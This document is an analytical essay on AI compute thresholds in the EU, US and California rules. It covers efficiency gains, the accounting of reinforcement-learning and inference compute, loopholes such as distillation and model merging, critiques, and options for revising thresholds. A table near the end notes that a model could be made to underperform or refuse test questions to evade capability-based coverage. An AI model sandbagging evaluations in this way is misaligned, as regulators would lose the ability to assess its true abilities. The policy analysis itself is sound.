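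The early evidence fits the forecast loosely. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, includes 33 models above 10^25, which had already reached the bottom of the range forecast for the end of that year. Three models have public estimates above 10^26, which matches the bottom of the range for that threshold. Both counts are probably too low, and the list stops too early to test the forecasts for 2026.

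Kumar and Manning also applied their method to 2020–2023, and every actual count fell within their 90 per cent intervals. This supports the forecast less than a test on new data would, because they had used data from the same years to build it. The share of computing that goes to training is especially uncertain. They cite an Epoch AI model in which it is 90 per cent in 2024 and 70 per cent in 2028, which would mean many more large models.

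They suggest that governments could respond by hiring more staff and reducing the duties for less risky models, or by excluding some models altogether.

### How quickly the same ability becomes cheaper

Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of r each year. The number of years before it falls tenfold is:

t = log 10 ÷ log r

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of r ranging from 3 to 60 in research from 2024 to 2026. The gap between those estimates makes an enormous difference within a few years.

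| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10^26 FLOP to become 10^25 | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^20 |

Biden's order set its threshold at 10^26 operations just over three years ago. At the lowest rate, a developer could now match a 10^26 model of that time with well under half the European threshold. At the highest rate, 60-fold a year, it would take only 4.6 × 10^20 operations, which a single A100 chip running at full speed performs in about two and a half weeks. It is not credible that one chip could train a model well beyond GPT-4 in that time, so the highest rate can hardly have applied to general ability for the whole period. It might still describe a particular skill or a short burst of progress.

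Estimates also differ because researchers measure progress in different ways. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses benchmark results to estimate each model's capability. It then identifies later models that match an earlier model's capability with less compute, and separately measures how much capability rises over time among models with about the same compute. The paper had too little data to tell whether progress depends on the scale of training, so a rate measured on small models may not hold near 10^26 FLOP. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, can also make the small model look more efficient than its training method is.

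*The Closing Window* warns that lowering the threshold will work only for a time. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, developers could train one on clusters too small for governments to monitor. If a single consumer graphics chip were eventually enough, rules based on compute would probably become unworkable.

Heim and Koessler point out that efficiency gains only determine the fastest a threshold might have to fall. If software companies get better at repairing flaws, for example, a given level of hacking ability does less harm, and the threshold can fall more slowly or even rise. Lowering the threshold also extends the duties to start-ups and universities that can least afford to comply. Cheaper chips bring more of these developers above a fixed threshold, but don't make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP any more dangerous.

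A newer, stronger model does not always take more compute to train. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. OpenAI appears to have gained more from reinforcement learning on a smaller model than it would have from another very large pre-training run. A threshold set between the two models' training compute would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

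### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Judging by GPT-5, Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute seems out of date. Reinforcement learning can now account for much of the difference between two models, and the usual formula for training compute, 6 × N × D, can miss most of the compute used for reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 20 trillion tokens of answers, and its developer trains it on 2 trillion of them. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six:

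Writing: 2 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

Training: 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

An outsider who knew only the number of training tokens would count 1.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the total. The European guidelines include both parts in the total, but only the developer has the records needed to add them up.

Synthetic data causes a similar problem. The guidelines exempt the compute used to generate it if the data is publicly accessible, so two developers could train identical models on identical text and report different totals. A developer slightly above 10^25 might even try to get below it by publishing its synthetic data, which would not change the model's abilities.

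### Four loopholes and their proposed repairs

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that can produce a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold. It covers the 2023 US order and the EU AI Act, and proposes a way to close the loophole each technique creates.

| Technique | Effect they estimate | Proposed repair |
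|---|---|---|
| Extensive fine-tuning | Can add general abilities at about 15 per cent of the original training compute | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent |
| Reusing a model, for example by distillation | Up to about 10 times less compute | Cover the new model if the original is above the threshold, or use a threshold ten times lower |
| Expanding a trained model with new, untrained parts | 20 to 76 per cent less compute | Lower the threshold to a half or a fifth of its usual level |
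| Using more compute for each answer | 100 to 1,000 times more per answer can replace about 100 times more training | Add the equivalent training compute to the total |

The 15 per cent figure comes from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted a 2 per cent fall in error, large enough to distinguish from chance. The compute this requires, as a multiple of the original amount, is:

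0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4 per cent, which they rounded up to 15. A 15 per cent rule would narrow the gap left by the EU's one-third cutoff, which lets a company push another developer's model past 10^25 FLOP without notifying the Commission. But the calculation treats fine-tuning as extra pre-training. If reinforcement learning yields more ability per operation than pre-training, a much smaller addition of compute could matter.

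### Distillation and hidden teachers

The proposed adjustment for distillation rests on weaker evidence. Pistillo and Villalobos assume that distillation reduces the compute needed tenfold, mainly because some distilled models are up to about ten times smaller than their "teachers", the models they learned from. But a smaller model is not always as capable. In one set of experiments they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, only a 2.5-fold reduction. The tenfold adjustment would lower the EU threshold for distilled models to 10^24 FLOP. That would cover DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, along with many harmless models.

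Their other proposed fix, covering any model whose teacher model is above the threshold, is more precise but harder to enforce. A start-up that trains on answers from a competitor's chatbot may not know how much compute the competitor used. A developer could also keep a large teacher model internal and sell only a smaller model trained on its outputs, and regulators could not apply the rule unless they knew about the teacher.

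Even the current European rule confuses some readers. The Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train a teacher model from a distilled model's total, but *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the original model's compute as counting towards the distilled version. A developer near the threshold could reach opposite conclusions about whether its distilled model crosses it, depending on which account it followed.

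### Compute spent after training

A model can often solve harder problems if it writes out long chains of reasoning or makes many attempts and picks the best. Both methods use inference compute, the operations a model performs when somebody uses it. *Beyond Training* compared existing rules that use training-compute thresholds and found that none imposes any duty tied to inference.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 operations to answer a request, and that raising this to 10^14 could make its performance comparable to that of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. They acknowledge that serving millions of customers this way would be very expensive, but an attacker might need only a few good answers.

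*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that gains from extra inference eventually level off unless researchers find better ways to use it. The paper also identifies the main objection to counting inference towards a threshold, which is that the total would depend on how people use the model. A developer cannot know before release how long each customer will let the model work on a problem, and may never know if the weights are public. Regulators could address this better in the tests than in the threshold, by requiring testers to give a covered model as much inference compute as a well-funded attacker could afford. Models with too little training compute to be covered would still go untested.

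### Merged models and larger systems

Developers can also combine models that others have trained. Suppose two companies each train a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and a third averages the two models' parameters into a new model, using almost no further compute. The new model draws on 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training. If one developer had done all the work, the European guidelines would count both training runs. With three companies, probably nobody has to notify the Commission, because each original model is below 10^25 FLOP and the third company's own contribution is far below one third.

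Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, raises the same question about systems in which several models handle a task in turn. Each model may be weak by itself, and the rules she examined did not specify whether to add up their compute. But adding it all up could push an ordinary product with a dozen small models over a threshold meant for the most advanced ones.

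### Hooker's critique and the reply

Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI developer Cohere, concluded that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Much of her case concerns scaling laws, which describe how well a model predicts text but are much less reliable for particular abilities. Researchers often derive these laws from fewer than 100 models. Nobody can therefore show that a specific danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. She also objects that a single threshold treats different kinds of models unfairly. For example, a model that serves many languages needs extra compute for each, but the extra compute does not make it more dangerous.

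She also found that small models were improving quickly. Among models with up to 13 billion parameters, the best daily entries on a public leaderboard rose from an average score of about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it appears, because a model's parameter count does not determine how much compute its training takes. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes as much compute to train as one with 80 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens. Some of the small models may have improved because their developers trained them for longer.

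Hooker argues that fixed thresholds work well for quantities that barely change, such as the birth weight below which a baby gets extra care. The relationship between compute and ability, however, changes every year. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper that draws on her essay, asks governments to consider thresholds that adjust over time and clearer rules for counting operations. Cohere has a commercial interest in which models the rules cover, but Hooker's technical arguments do not depend on that interest.

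Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the threshold's role as a first filter, whose mistakes later tests can correct. They also expected efficiency to improve gradually and refinements to help large models at least as much as small ones, so that a small model would rarely overtake one trained with many times more compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* similarly argues that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 now appears to be an exception, but neither argument requires capability to track compute perfectly.

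Those tests, however, reach only the models that the threshold covers. An imprecise threshold is acceptable as a first filter only if it is low enough to miss few dangerous models, or if officials can add the ones it misses. The EU's rule is therefore much easier to defend as a first filter than California's, which has a higher threshold and does not let officials designate models below it.

### Ways to update or replace the threshold

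Proposals for an ageing compute threshold range from reviewing the number more often to measuring something other than compute. They differ in who can determine whether a model must be tested, and whether they can do so early enough to test it before release.

| Method | Who can calculate it | When | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic review | The regulator sets the figure; developers compare their models with it | Before training | Release a model before a lower threshold takes effect |
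| Threshold relative to the largest training run | Anyone who knows the compute of the largest run | Before training, if the regulator publishes the figure | Overstate a large run, which raises the threshold for other models |
| Effective compute | Mainly the developer | After training | Choose a favourable comparison or make the model underperform |
| Public capability index | Independent testers with access to the model | After training; before release only if the developer cooperates | Make the model underperform or refuse test questions |
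| Compute with designation | The developer for compute; the authority for designation | Compute before training; designation once the authority knows about the model | Keep quiet about the abilities of an efficient model |

**Periodic review** is the smallest change. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed regular review periods and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. Heim and Koessler suggested that US officials examine their threshold at least every couple of months. The FRONTIER Act would require a review only every two years and would not allow the compute threshold to be lowered. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls ninefold in two years. If it falls sixfold a year, it falls 36-fold over the same period.

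A review also needs a method for choosing the new threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes compute thresholds for pausing AI development, notes that appointing an expert panel does not settle how the panel should decide. It suggests using capability tests to calibrate the threshold. For example, a regulator could test a sample of models just below the threshold each year and lower it if any proved dangerous. Officials would then find at least some of the dangerous models that normally go untested because they fall below the threshold.

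**A threshold relative to the largest training run** would adjust automatically. Kumar and Manning considered covering every new model trained with compute within a factor of ten of the largest run. Under that rule, their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, although the 90 per cent intervals run from 6 to 35. A regulator could make the rule predictable by fixing the reference model every three months.

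Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is the largest training run with a public estimate, so the threshold today would be a tenth of that, about 5 × 10^25. That would include a new model like Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) and leave out one like Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25). If a company then trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and a competitor's new model like Opus 4 would no longer need testing, even though it would be no safer. This approach keeps the regulator's workload stable, but it worsens the problem of dangerous models trained efficiently enough to fall below the threshold.

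Hooker's version would rank models by several measures and select the top 5 to 10 per cent each year. She expected this to guarantee a predictable number of models, but the number would depend on how many were ranked. Pistillo and Villalobos report that Hugging Face listed more than a million models at the end of 2024, 5 per cent of which would be more than 50,000, so the regulator would first have to decide which models to rank. It would also have to use the previous year's ranking, since it could not complete the current one until all the year's models were out.

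**Effective compute**, which the first company frameworks used, accounts for efficiency more directly, but the result depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. After two years of threefold annual gains, 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to 9 × 10^24 under the old methods, just below the European threshold. If the annual gains were 60-fold, it would be equivalent to 3.6 × 10^27, more than any publicly known model has used. A developer could measure its own progress instead, but Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation because there is no standard way to calculate it and outsiders would need trade secrets to check the result.

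A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 took a similar approach. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. No model trained with that much compute was publicly known in 2024, so developers would have had nothing to compare theirs with. The final bill dropped this test.

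**A public capability index** would avoid that problem by scoring models directly, perhaps with the methods in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It could identify an efficient model however the developer trained it. But *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, points out that models quickly reach the top of benchmarks, which testers keep replacing. It therefore supports using compute for now and calls for an optional capability-based route. A general score could also hide a dangerous skill, so Hooker recommends including tests for the specific risks that worry governments.

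**Compute with designation**, the EU's approach, can cover one efficient model without lowering the threshold, which would also cover every other model of the same size. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that a distilled model below 10^25 FLOP may still meet the EU's legal test based on benchmarks. But nobody has to report such a model, so the Commission may first learn about it from its public release, too late for pre-release testing.

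ESM3, a model for working with proteins, was trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk, partly because of the kinds of input and output it handles. The Commission would first have to accept that a model specialising in proteins is general-purpose. Otherwise, ESM3 would remain outside these rules however far the Commission lowered the compute threshold.
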